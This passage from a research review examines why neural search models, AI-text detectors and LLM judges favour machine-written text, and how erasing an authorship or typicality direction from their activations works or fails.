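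Wang and colleagues also explain source bias mathematically. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that changing a passage's embedding in ways that make the passage more predictable also raises its relevance score. Source bias would then be an inherent result of building search models on language models, and better search models should have more of it. However, models trained without relevance labels have mixed preferences, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation because they also start from pre-trained language models.

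Two direct checks found little evidence that perplexity explains the relevance scores. Across about 57.6 million query-passage pairs, Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.021 to −0.033 between perplexity and score in the five models trained on relevance labels, so perplexity explains about 0.1 percent of the variation at most. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the search model itself by attaching a word-predicting layer to it. The more predictable version of a passage got the higher relevance score in about half of the pairs, and in only 42 percent for Contriever on SciFact. However, the attached layer may measure the modified model's perplexity poorly, because it had not been trained to work with that model.

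Perplexity is nevertheless useful for correcting the bias. The correction by Wang and colleagues replaces each score with

*score − β × perplexity*

Since *β* is usually negative, unpredictable passages gain points, whoever wrote them. With *β* estimated from 128 examples, ANCE's preference on a set of medical queries went from −33.6 to −1.9. The percentage scale is the same as in the table of training texts, but here it is applied to the top three results. On SCIDOCS, a dataset of scientific papers, the correction overshot for all six models, with BERT going from −2.9 to +29.2. Ranking quality usually fell by less than 2 points out of 100, though BERT lost almost 8 on the medical queries.

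Huang and colleagues compared this correction with their own edit on the same five datasets, ignoring the sign of the bias:

| Search model | Bias remaining after removing the direction (%) | Bias remaining after correcting for perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 14 | 83 |
| RetroMAE | 48 | 49 |
| coCondenser | 52 | 64 |
| TAS-B | 65 | 66 |
| DRAGON | 67 | 65 |

For three of the five models, adjusting for a single measure of a passage's predictability worked about as well as removing a direction computed from known authors. That doesn't prove that the direction encodes predictability, since the two methods could remove different parts of the bias. Testing them together would help to settle this, because if they remove the same part, the combination should do little better than either alone.

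### Whether the machine text deserves its rank

Some of the preference for machine-written text may be legitimate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that machine rewrites may be more coherent and pleasant to read, although they worry that favoring them discourages human authors. If a search model learned from people's relevance labels to prefer clear answers, it would be doing what its developers wanted. The formula for the best possible score supports this view, because it includes the artifact term only if that term helps predict which passages people marked as relevant.

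The training experiment provides weak evidence for the same thing. Models that learned from answers to other queries were less biased, but their ranking quality was 0.015 to 0.018 lower than that of models trained on the standard mixture. Perhaps some of what they failed to learn was useful for distinguishing passages that answer questions from passages that don't. The erasure experiment is evidence against this, since erasure removed part of the bias with almost no loss of ranking quality. However, NDCG measures relevance, so it could miss that a model had become less sensitive to clarity among relevant passages.

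If a preference came only from better writing, it should also be fairly stable across competent search models. But on NQ320K, Contriever's preference between the same two sets of texts reversed depending on whether it was trained on the human passages or on their machine versions, so the preference cannot simply reflect which set is better.

Wang and colleagues give another reason not to accept the preference for machine-written text as it stands. Predictability may be a reasonable sign of coherence when people write all the passages, but language models choose probable words, so their text can be more predictable without being more relevant. They suggest that lower perplexity, which means more predictable text, should perhaps stop counting in a passage's favor below some threshold.

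The three studies of source bias treat equal placement of human and machine text as the fair result. None of them asked readers who didn't know which text was machine-written which version of a passage they would rather find. Laurito and colleagues did ask such a question about product descriptions. If readers somewhat preferred the machine versions of the passages, some of the bias left after erasure would not need removing.

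## Removing the machine-likeness direction from AI-text detectors

An experiment on an AI-text detector can show what else the machine-written direction contains, and therefore what else erasing it would change in a judge. But because detectors score authorship rather than quality, the experiment cannot show whether erasure makes a judge fairer.

The most direct evidence comes from a May 2026 study by Smirnov. Detectors often classify formal human prose as machine-written. They rated the median formal essay by a native English speaker as 99.5 percent likely to be AI-written, but gave real machine text sampled at a high temperature only 10.5 percent. Smirnov tried to remove the cause of these errors without making the detectors worse at recognizing text from unfamiliar generators.

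Most of the experiments used detectors fine-tuned from ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. These are encoders, whose attention runs in both directions, whereas judges are decoders, whose attention runs only backward. Smirnov usually set a detector's threshold so that it caught 90 percent of machine texts, then counted how many human texts it wrongly flagged. These are the results for one ELECTRA detector:

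| Human writing | Wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| Formal essays by native speakers | 8.0 |
| arXiv papers | 7.1 |
| New York Times articles | 0.8 |
| Reddit explanations | 0.5 |
| Exam essays by learners of English | About 0.1 |

False-alarm rates depend heavily on which machine texts the detector is set to catch. When ELECTRA was set to catch 90 percent of the text from unfamiliar generators, it wrongly flagged 69 percent of the formal essays. The rates also vary between detectors. When Smirnov set eight detectors to wrongly flag 5 percent of informal human texts, four of them flagged 71 to 98 percent of the formal essays, and the other four flagged 2 to 12 percent. Epoch AI found that three commercial detectors did well on human text, except that one of them, Originality.ai, raised 19 false alarms.

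### Typicality or formality?

Smirnov's explanation is that language models already have a direction representing how typical a text is, and that training a detector mostly amplifies it. In nine decoders with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, none trained as detectors, a text's position along this direction separated machine from human writing with an AUROC of 93 to 99 percent. The separation remained when the texts had the same length.

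A matching test suggests that detectors rely on the direction. When Smirnov compared machine and human texts with the same internal typicality, AUROC on unfamiliar generators fell from 85 to 58 percent. However, AUROC did not collapse when Smirnov repeated the study with Chinese text and Python code, where several other cues also identified the unfamiliar generator.

A detector that responds to typicality will confuse typical human prose with machine text. The ideal test compares two probabilities:

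*log P(text | machine) − log P(text | human)*

Formal prose is fairly probable under models of both machine text and human text, so the two terms largely cancel. Perplexity reflects only the first term. Smirnov restored the second with a copy of GPT-2 further trained on human text. AUROC for distinguishing machine text from New York Times articles rose from 84 to 99 percent, and AUROC for distinguishing it from formal essays rose from 81 to 91 percent. According to Smirnov, such corrections make detectors worse at catching text from unfamiliar generators.

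"Typicality" may be the wrong name for the direction. Smirnov defines it as predictability to a language model, but a text's position along the direction (its internal typicality) agrees poorly with its perplexity under a separate model (its external perplexity). In the Chinese experiment, the detector wrongly flagged 14.5 percent of formal Wikipedia text and 1.8 percent of informal text. This gap shrank by 88.5 percent among texts with the same internal typicality, but by 0.7 percent among texts with the same external perplexity. In Python code, internal typicality predicted the detector's scores, but external perplexity did not.

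The machine-likeness direction is also close to the direction for formality, with an average cosine of about 0.8 across 16 models. Within the three main detectors, directions for typicality, formality and even capitalization had cosines of 0.74 to 0.998. The results would look much the same if the detectors were responding to formal register.

Two other studies also suggest that the machine-likeness direction captures more than a text's overall predictability. Quaremba and colleagues compared their probes with a detector that uses only a text's likelihood. On four writing tasks, including summarizing and restyling, the likelihood detector performed at about chance, with an AUROC of 43 to 52 percent, while the probes reached 90 to 98 percent.

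Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used professional editing as a natural experiment. They ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, before and after an editor polished the language. The table shows results for five of the detectors on manuscripts from before ChatGPT.

| Detector | Type | Flagged before editing (%) | Flagged after editing (%) |
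|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Token probabilities | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| LastDE+ | Token probabilities | 19.9 | 27.3 |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7 | 7.6 |

If polishing makes prose more typical, the first two detectors responded as Smirnov's account predicts. MAGE did the opposite, although it is a trained classifier like those Smirnov studied. The editing may have been too light to test the account properly, since it hardly changed word length or reading difficulty. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

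Smirnov's finding that detectors almost never flag writing by learners of English also seems to conflict with a well-known earlier test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell (2026) recounts in *Who Wrote This?*. In that test, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of 91 essays by non-native speakers. The threshold may explain part of the conflict. In Smirnov's experiments, a detector flagged 46.5 percent of texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, at its default threshold, but none at the threshold that caught 90 percent of machine texts. Liang's test also used different detectors, some of which may have relied more directly on perplexity, which tends to be low for text with simple vocabulary.

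### The comparison group can reverse the direction

Even the sign of the direction depends on who wrote the human texts. When Smirnov compared New York Times articles with text from 2025 commercial models, the original encoders' AUROC was between 25 and 50 percent. An AUROC below 50 percent means that the human articles usually lie further toward the machine end than the machine texts do.

Laubrock found the same kind of reversal in German. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, probes trained on newspaper articles ranked chat messages the wrong way, with sensitivities equivalent to an AUROC of about 34 to 37 percent. The authorship directions for the two kinds of text had a cosine of about −0.2, so erasing the newspaper direction would leave about 98 percent of the chat direction's length. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, points to a similar problem with lexical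 diversity, because whether machine text is more or less diverse than human text depends on the human group used for comparison.

A judge's direction computed from machine text and casual human writing could therefore mostly reflect formality. Erasing it might then change how the judge treats formal and informal human writers without affecting whatever makes it prefer machine text to equally formal human text.

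### The part that transfers to new generators

To find out what fine-tuning adds, Smirnov split each detector's score into an inherited part, which a linear function of the original model's activations can predict, and a remainder, which comes from fine-tuning. The table shows how well each part identified text from unfamiliar generators in the two later experiments.

| Source of the score | AUROC, Chinese (%) | AUROC, Python code (%) |
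|---|---|---|
| Inherited part | 82.5 | 99.4 |
| Remainder | 64.8 | 73 |
| Complete detector | 86.9 | Not reported |

The inherited part accounts for most of the detectors' performance. In the English detectors, the remainder also helped on familiar generators, with an AUROC of 63 to 86 percent, but Smirnov reports that this signal did not transfer to new ones. The Chinese and Python results are less clear-cut, since both remainders did better than chance.

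A probe on the original activations reached 89 percent on text from unfamiliar English generators, compared with 83 percent for a fully fine-tuned detector. The probe needed only about 25 labeled texts of each kind, but it had an advantage because these came from the new setting. Without examples from that setting, it reached 75 percent, so fine-tuning did help with new generators.

The typicality direction contains little information about which model wrote a text. A classifier using only this direction identified the generator about 1.4 times as often as chance, compared with about 6 times for one using the full activations. Erasing a similar direction from a judge would therefore be more relevant to a shared preference for machine text than to self-preference.

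### What happened when Smirnov removed the direction

Smirnov tried several ways of removing typicality, some on finished detectors and some during training. Unless otherwise noted, the table shows false flags on formal essays when the detector catches 90 percent of machine texts.

| Method | Human texts wrongly flagged (%) | AUROC on unfamiliar generators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the direction from a finished detector | 5.5 → 4.7 | Changed by at most 0.5 points |
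| LEACE | Up by 10.7 points | Little change |
| Penalizing correlation with typicality during training | 40 → 98 (RoBERTa) | 89 → 4 (RoBERTa) |
| Adversarial training | 21 → 32 (news, default threshold) | 76 → 16 |

LEACE did what it guarantees. It reduced the linear signal along the direction from 5.0 to 0.000006, yet the detector wrongly flagged more formal essays than before. A simple model that Smirnov uses for illustration helps to explain this. If essay scores and machine-text scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are *Δ* standard deviations apart, a detector that catches 90 percent of machine texts wrongly flags this share of essays:

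*P(Z > Δ − 1.28)*

*Z* is a standard normal variable. At a rate of 5.5 percent, *Δ* is about 2.9. If that was the rate before LEACE was applied, the 10.7-point increase means *Δ* fell to about 2.3. The erased direction had apparently helped to separate formal essays from machine texts, which are often even more typical. Without it, the detector flagged more essays to catch the same share of machine texts.

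Adversarial training, which rewards a detector for hiding typicality from a second model, failed differently, by reversing the signal instead of removing it. Its AUROC of 16 percent is as far from chance as 84 percent, so the detector still separated the unfamiliar machine texts from human ones, but it usually scored the human texts as more machine-like. The correlation penalty reversed the signal more strongly, with an AUROC of 4 percent in RoBERTa.

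Subtracting the direction helped one publicly available detector separate one group of human texts, New York Times articles, from machine text. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of the articles, the detector caught no machine text before the edit and 90.4 percent after it, and AUROC rose from 95.5 to 99.1 percent. This improvement is an exception to Smirnov's description of the edit as moving errors around without removing them. On commercial models from 2025, however, the share of machine texts caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell from 81.8 to 74.1 percent, and the detector flagged more formal essays.

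Erasing information other than the shared direction can help a detector generalize. Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, used LEACE to remove information about sentence structure from RoBERTa's embeddings. Average accuracy rose from 73.0 to 75.1 percent on unfamiliar kinds of writing, and from 82.8 to 83.1 percent on unfamiliar generators. The researchers argue that the differences in sentence structure between machine and human texts vary with the subject and the generator. The same edit did not help Phi-2, a decoder.

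### Slopes within groups and levels between them

The correlation penalty can succeed by its own measure and still leave the harm in place. Suppose a detector scores four human texts, where a higher score means more machine-like and surprise is the logarithm of perplexity:

| Human text | Surprise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First informal text | 3 | 1 |
| Second informal text | 5 | 3 |
| First formal text | 1 | 3 |
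| Second formal text | 3 | 5 |

Over all four texts, surprise and score have a correlation of zero. Yet the formal texts score 2 points higher on average, and a threshold of 4 flags one of them and neither informal text. The covariance has two parts:

*total = average covariance within groups + covariance of the group averages*

Within each group, the score rises with surprise, which contributes +1. Formal texts are less surprising than the other group but score higher, so the difference between the groups contributes −1. The penalty depends only on the total.

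Something similar happened in training. The overall correlation between surprise and score shrank to 0.03, but within each group more surprising texts now received higher scores, the reverse of the usual pattern. The correlations were 0.12 for New York Times articles, 0.36 for informal human answers and 0.74 for machine text. The average score of formal writing barely moved. The canceling also depends on how many texts come from each group, so it can fail when a new generator changes the mixture.

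Smirnov then penalized the correlation within each group separately, which rules out this kind of canceling. In the example, a detector could satisfy the new penalty by scoring both informal texts 2 and both formal texts 4. The slopes would be flat, but the 2-point gap would remain. In the real detectors, the slopes did become flatter, with the correlation for news articles weakening from −0.31 to −0.20. But the articles' average score rose from −0.27, on the human side, to +1.67, on the machine side.

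Favoritism in a judge is also a difference in average score between human and machine texts. Training could make the judge's scores independent of perplexity within each group and still leave that difference unchanged.

### The limits of removing one axis

Smirnov proves three propositions about detectors that flag formal human prose too often. All three assume a rank-one premise, under which a human text's chance of being flagged depends only on its position along the typicality axis, never falls as typicality rises, and follows the same rule for every group of writers.

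The first proposition is about recalibration, which means changing the detector's threshold or rescaling its scores without knowing who wrote a text. Recalibration can reduce false flags by letting more machine texts through, or the reverse, but it cannot give formal and informal writers equal rates of false flags unless the detector does no better than chance.

The second sets a minimum rate of wrongly flagged essays for detectors that use only the typicality axis. If the share of machine texts in a range of typicality never exceeds the share of formal essays in it by more than 60 percentage points, any such detector that catches 90 percent of machine texts must wrongly flag at least 30 percent of the essays.

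According to the third proposition, a detector can get below this minimum only by using information outside the axis. If machine texts and formal essays overlap on the axis but differ elsewhere, removing the axis can protect formal writers and preserve detection of familiar generators, so the proposition supports erasure in that case. The difficulty with unfamiliar generators is an experimental result. Smirnov says no theorem shows that every method of removing typicality must make a detector less general.

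The evidence for the premise is weaker for unfamiliar generators, which are the focus of Smirnov's main claims. One direction reproduces at least 99 percent of a detector's AUROC on familiar generators, but the detectors need 3 to 10 directions on unfamiliar ones. The paper also reports two very different cosines between typicality and the detector's decision. It gives 0.79 when explaining why subtraction affects ELECTRA, but 0.10 when checking that the typicality measure captures something other than the decision. The two figures come from different estimates of the decision direction, and perpendicular directions can still give correlated scores. Even so, the lower figure fits poorly with a decision that depends on typicality alone.

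Smirnov also acknowledges that a signal of authorship remains after human and machine texts are matched for perplexity, and calls typicality dominant but not exclusive. Erasing typicality would leave this signal, which a judge could still use to favor machine text.

Another approach, adding a few dozen labeled formal human texts to the simple probes' training data, corrected the false flags without reducing detection of unfamiliar generators. But reducing false flags for one group sometimes increased them for another. In one experiment with a strong penalty, the false flag rate fell to 14 percent for formal essays but rose to 80 percent for learners of English.

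The exception most relevant to judges is a detector that Smirnov built from Llama 3 8B, a decoder. It wrongly flagged 61 percent of New York Times articles. The rank-one premise failed because the typicality axis was almost perpendicular to the decision direction, with a cosine of 0.01. Formal texts lay 52 to 58 units from ordinary human texts along the typicality axis and 7 to 8 units along the decision direction. At that cosine, a 55-unit shift in typicality moves a text only about half a unit along the decision direction, so typicality directly accounts for less than a tenth of the shift in the decision. Subtracting the axis did not reduce the false flags, but changing the threshold cut them from 61 to 16 percent, and the detector still caught 90 percent of machine texts. A judge built on a similar model might likewise represent typicality without relying on it.

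## Why a verdict can survive erasure

The detector built on Llama 3 8B kept its false flags after losing the typicality axis, and a judge could likewise keep its favoritism after a researcher erases authorship from its activations. The edit may not have removed what the judge uses, so this result would not show that authorship never affected the verdicts. A probe can find a direction that the judge does not use, or one that mixes authorship with other features. Traces of authorship can remain in a form that linear probes miss, and later layers can rebuild what an earlier edit removed. Most of the evidence for these failures comes from word vectors, BERT and other small models.

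### Erasing a direction the model ignores

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how well BERT still predicted words that were visible in its input. Before any edit, BERT predicted about 94 percent of them correctly. As a control, the researchers removed an equal number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Always guessing the most common class (%) | Word prediction after erasure (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
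|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe for the start of a phrase did 26 points better than guessing, yet erasing that information did not hurt word prediction. For types of names, the probe beat guessing by only 7 points, but erasure lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points. Erasing phrase boundaries barely changed the probabilities BERT gave to all possible words, so the unchanged accuracy is not the result of large changes cancelling out. An experiment on a judge should likewise record both each choice and its probability.

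Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In another version of the test, which hid the target words from BERT, erasing information about where phrases end reduced BERT's performance most at layer 6 of 12. An unchanged output therefore shows only that nothing after the edited layer needed the erased information.

The choice of direction matters as much as the choice of layer. In the earlier example with length and style, the probe's direction pointed almost entirely toward style. If an edit deleted this direction, a judge that scored texts by length alone would keep 92 percent of its favoritism.

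Similarly, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports that in language models, the vector that best detects a concept can be very different from the one that steers the model toward it, even when both operations are linear.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, found such a mismatch in Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text. They gave it prompts containing a falsehood, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". In 25 cases the model answered as if the falsehood were true, although the correct name ranked among the top ten tokens when the researchers converted its activations at layers 19 to 29 into vocabulary scores.

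They then deleted one direction at a time from those layers and had the model answer again. Deleting the direction of a probe trained to detect false premises restored none of the 25 correct answers. Deleting the direction for the false name restored 11 and made 3 answers worse. Deleting the direction for the correct name, the direction for an unrelated word or a random direction also restored none.

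The probe may have failed partly because the researchers deleted its direction in the wrong layers. The probe was 77 percent accurate at layer 10 but only about 61 percent accurate at layers 19 to 29, and the study reports no deletion at layer 10. The evidence is also narrow, since 18 of the 25 prompts presented the falsehood in the same way.

The direction that did work represents a particular word, not the idea of a false premise. When Davide and Collovà deleted the direction for the correct name from 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, the name disappeared from 99 answers. In a judge, the closest equivalent would be deleting the direction for the answer "B", which would change many verdicts without showing why the judge had preferred B.

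A researcher could test whether the judge can use an authorship direction at all by asking the edited model who wrote the text. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment, removing their vector reduced Llama's claims of authorship. If the edit changes the answer about authorship but not the verdict, the verdict probably does not depend on the direction. If it changes neither, the model may never use the erased direction, and the unchanged verdict is weak evidence about authorship.

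### Erasing more than authorship, or less

A probe can also go wrong by combining authorship with a feature that is correlated with it. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that this can happen even when the features of the concept being probed are enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose a judge represents each text by an authorship value and a quality value. Ordinary machine texts lie at (1, 1) and ordinary human texts at (−1, −1). Some poor texts that are unmistakably machine-written lie at (3, −1), and some good texts that are unmistakably human lie at (−3, 1). A probe that uses only authorship separates machine from human texts perfectly, and the closest texts lie 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that weights authorship and quality equally also separates them perfectly, and every text lies 1.41 units from its boundary.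 Training that maximizes the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the closest texts, will therefore produce the second probe.

If *a* is a text's authorship value and *q* its quality value, deleting the mixed probe's direction changes them to

*new authorship = (a − q) / 2*

*new quality = (q − a) / 2*

The edit fails in two ways. The unmistakable machine and human texts still differ by 4 units in authorship, down from 6, so the edit leaves much of that information in place. And a judge that scored only quality now penalizes machine texts, because the edited quality value includes a negative *a* term.

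The proof assumes that the model stores the concept and the task in separate features, and that the probe maximizes its margin. To test whether the problem arises without those assumptions, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept. The classifiers could not have learned to use the concept, so erasing it with INLP should have left their accuracy unchanged. One classifier decided whether a sentence contradicted another, and the erased concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever contradiction and negation were correlated in the data given to INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. The accuracy of classifiers for two kinds of tweets fell below 60 percent.

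Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy began to drop did not solve the problem. In an artificial data set, the classifier depended on the concept more than it had before the edit. After the edit, changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

These results make a fall in performance after erasure weaker evidence that the model used the erased concept. Elazar and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They gave BERT the erased property back as an extra input and retrained its output layer, reasoning that accuracy should recover if the edit had removed only that property. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech. For grammatical relations between words, where INLP had removed 738 directions, it reached only 73.8 percent, so the edit had also destroyed much other information. The objection does not apply to the result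 for phrase boundaries, because erasing them did not make word prediction worse.

Kumar and colleagues wrote before LEACE existed and tested only INLP and adversarial training. But LEACE can also remove some information about quality when it erases authorship.

They recommend trying any eraser on a classifier known to ignore the concept. For a judge, a researcher could train a small scoring model on its activations using only human-written texts. If the authorship eraser changes how that model ranks human texts by quality, the edit removes more than authorship. Kumar and colleagues also propose a score for how much a classifier relies on the concept:

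*spuriousness = |1 − accuracy / accuracy of a clean classifier|*

Both accuracies are measured on cases that break the usual correlation. Here, those cases would be good human texts and poor machine texts. If a clean classifier gets 80 percent of them right and the edited judge gets 60 percent, the score is 0.25.

### Traces that remain after a linear edit

An edit can remove the intended direction and still leave texts by the same kind of author close together. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found similar clustering in word vectors after two attempts to remove gender bias. One method deleted each word's component along a gender direction. The other trained new vectors so that most of the gender information went into a single entry, which users could drop.

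After the deletion, "nurse" was no longer especially close to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without giving it their gender associations. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the edit. The match was 85.6 percent for the second method. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the gender association of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy for the first method and 96.5 percent for the second.

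Some of this hidden information was linear. The clustering algorithm, k-means, always separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have matched its 92.5 percent accuracy on the same words. Deleting one direction had left other linear traces of gender, which LEACE or repeated rounds of INLP could have removed. The neural network that could still detect gender after INLP is better evidence of nonlinear traces.

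A judge could use either kind of trace. Attention compares vectors, and two similar vectors usually stay similar after one component is removed from both. After erasure, the lamp description might have no component along the authorship direction but still resemble the answers the judge learned to reward in training, many of which a model may have written.

A researcher can look for such traces by training new classifiers, including nonlinear ones, on the edited activations, as Simai and colleagues did to measure what their eraser had left behind. Gonen and Goldberg's test of neighbors also applies here. In a balanced collection of texts on a single topic, about half of a machine-written text's nearest neighbors should also be machine-written if no trace of authorship remains.

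Finding a trace of authorship does not show that the judge uses it. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the nonlinear traces too, for instance with MANCE++, and measure the verdicts again. If favoritism falls only after this second edit, and the judge still correctly ranks texts by the same kind of author, then the judge was probably using the traces that the linear edit left behind.

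### Later layers rebuild the concept

If later layers can recompute authorship, a linear probe may fail completely at the edited layer and succeed again soon afterward. In the model from *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, LEACE removed a measure of spatial extent, but the measure reappeared in the attention step of the next block. A new probe could then predict it with an *R²* of 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

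The same edit also made redshift, a different property, harder to read. The probe's score for redshift fell by 0.105 at the edited layer. At the end of the encoder it was still 0.054 lower, about half the initial drop, even though the target property had returned almost completely.

The model may have rebuilt the measure from other positions or from nonlinear traces left in the edited activations, and the experiment does not distinguish between these two sources.

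*On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) reports erasing the speaker's gender from the input to each layer of a speech-recognition model in turn. Linear probes then did little better than chance on those inputs, but nonlinear probes could still detect gender, especially in the early layers. Linear probes could usually detect gender again in a layer's output, except in the last two layers.

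Elazar and colleagues measured the same kind of recovery in BERT. When BERT could see the words, removing part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes at later layers by only 6 to 13 points, while removing it from the upper layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. The pattern reversed when the researchers hid the target words. After an edit at layer 2, later probes reached only 33 to 42 percent accuracy, close to the 32 percent they would get by always guessing the most common part of speech.

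One plausible explanation is that BERT can recover a visible word's part of speech from other information about the word, but has to build it up gradually from context when the word is missing. A judge always sees the text it is judging, so its situation resembles that of the visible word, where early edits had little lasting effect.

A researcher can check for this by training new probes at every layer after the edit, both on the text and on the question that follows. If the researcher edits only the words of the lamp description and authorship reappears at the question, attention has carried it there from traces that the edit missed. The researcher can then try concept scrubbing, but not with INLP. Belrose and colleagues warn that applying INLP at many layers turns a model's output into gibberish.

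Editing only the last layer would leave no later layers to rebuild the erased information, but it would show little about what caused the preference. If the judge prefers machine text, activations at the final position differ between machine and human texts partly because they already contain the verdict. Erasing that difference would necessarily remove the preference, whatever its cause.

### Where a judge forms its verdict

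An edit must also come before the judge uses the information. To see where that happens, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced how five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters arrive at a rating from 1 to 5. The tasks included judging grammar, similarity of meaning, customer reviews and chatbot answers.

The researchers paired prompts that deserved different ratings. For every connection between two components of the model, such as an attention head and a later feed-forward block, they estimated

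*importance = gradient at the receiver · (sender's activation in prompt 1 − sender's activation in prompt 2)*

The gradient measures how much a small change in the receiver's input would change the expected rating. The researchers then ran prompt 2 with the most important connections restored to their values from prompt 1. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

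Many of the same components were important when the models had to give a yes-or-no answer. Feldhus and colleagues call this shared part the latent evaluator and locate it in the middle-to-late layers. Separate branches closer to the output convert its result into the requested format and can distort that result. For example, Gemma 3 12B gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

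The separation is clearest in Qwen2.5 7B. When the researchers copied the shared part's activations from a top-rated prompt into a yes-or-no prompt, this model switched to the positive answer in at least 99 percent of cases on three tasks. For chatbot answers, the other four models switched in only 5 to 41 percent of cases. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the lower rates mostly to the output branches, but acknowledge that the copied activations might depend on the format.

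The study did not examine authorship, but it suggests where information about authorship would have to enter. If a judge favors machine text in both ratings and yes-or-no answers, the information probably reaches the part of the model that both formats share, so an eraser should act before that part. If the favoritism appears in only one format, it may arise in that format's branch. After an edit in the middle layers, the model would then have several layers in which to rebuild that information before using it. Measuring favoritism in both formats would help a researcher decide where to edit.

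Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, estimate the timing more precisely. They had 41 open judges compare two answers, then copied the activation at the final position from a run with the answers swapped. The copied activation first reversed the verdict at a median of 58 percent of the model's depth, about layer 19 of 32. The final verdict could be read directly from the activations only at 91 percent, about layer 29.

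This estimate is approximate because it comes from ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs of answers per judge. But if the final position already holds enough information to decide the verdict by layer 19, erasing authorship from the text's words after that layer may be too late. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed much later, at 90 to 100 percent of the model's depth. The best layer to edit could therefore depend on whether the judge compares texts or scores them one at a time.

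### What edits have done to other biases

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tried to remove two familiar biases from these judges. Switching off the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33 to 54 percent, compared with about 3 percent for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced position bias on others by 51 percent.

Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction for length in each judge's activations and projected it out. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, so the edit slightly overcorrected. Adding vectors for such directions changed about 67 percent of verdicts. They also mention directions for quality, but give no separate result for removing one.

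The length experiment is the closest precedent for erasing authorship, because a linear edit removed a bias from judges that generate their own verdicts. But the judges' agreement with human preferences did not improve. Perhaps the edit corrected some verdicts and made about as many others wrong, or mostly affected pairs where the human preference was close to arbitrary. Removing favoritism could likewise make a judge more even-handed without making it more accurate.

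A judge's activations can contain information about which answer people prefer even when the judge gives the opposite verdict. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is worse, 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6 percent of the time, averaged over both answer orders. A probe on the same judges' activations reached 84.6 percent. Much of that success came from superficial features, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9 percent. But with the influence of length, position and other surface features removed, the probe still reached 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for shuffled labels.

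Mukherjee and Sitaram used probes to show that judges' activations contain information about human preferences, and they showed that editing certain components changes the verdict. They do not claim that a judge used the information their probes detected when it formed its verdict. One reason for this caution is that the depth at which an edit could first reverse a judge's verdict had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much the probe improved on that judge's verdicts.

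The study also found that ranking components by their direct contribution to the answer, a common shortcut, is an unreliable way to choose which ones to edit. The ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects of switching the components off. About 82 percent of the biased effect was indirect, passing through other components before reaching the answer. If authorship has a similarly indirect effect, the components that seem most responsible for favoritism may be the wrong ones to edit.

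### The experiment on judges that is still missing

No published study appears to have erased authorship from a generative judge, with LEACE or a similar method, and then measured its verdicts. Barzdukas and colleagues came closest with a steering experiment, but they added vectors and did not test whether the judge normally depends on them. Chae and colleagues call for research on how judges internally represent whether a text is their own. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a self-preference win rate of 55.3 percent, but they measured only the judges' behavior and did not look for a direction behind it.

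The length experiment could serve as a template because it used open judges and a simple projection, but length is an easier target than authorship. Researchers can count words, so they can construct pairs that differ in length and little else, then check the edited judge on new pairs made the same way. Machine authorship has no such independent measure. Even when researchers know who wrote a text, they can't vary its author while keeping its style and quality exactly the same.
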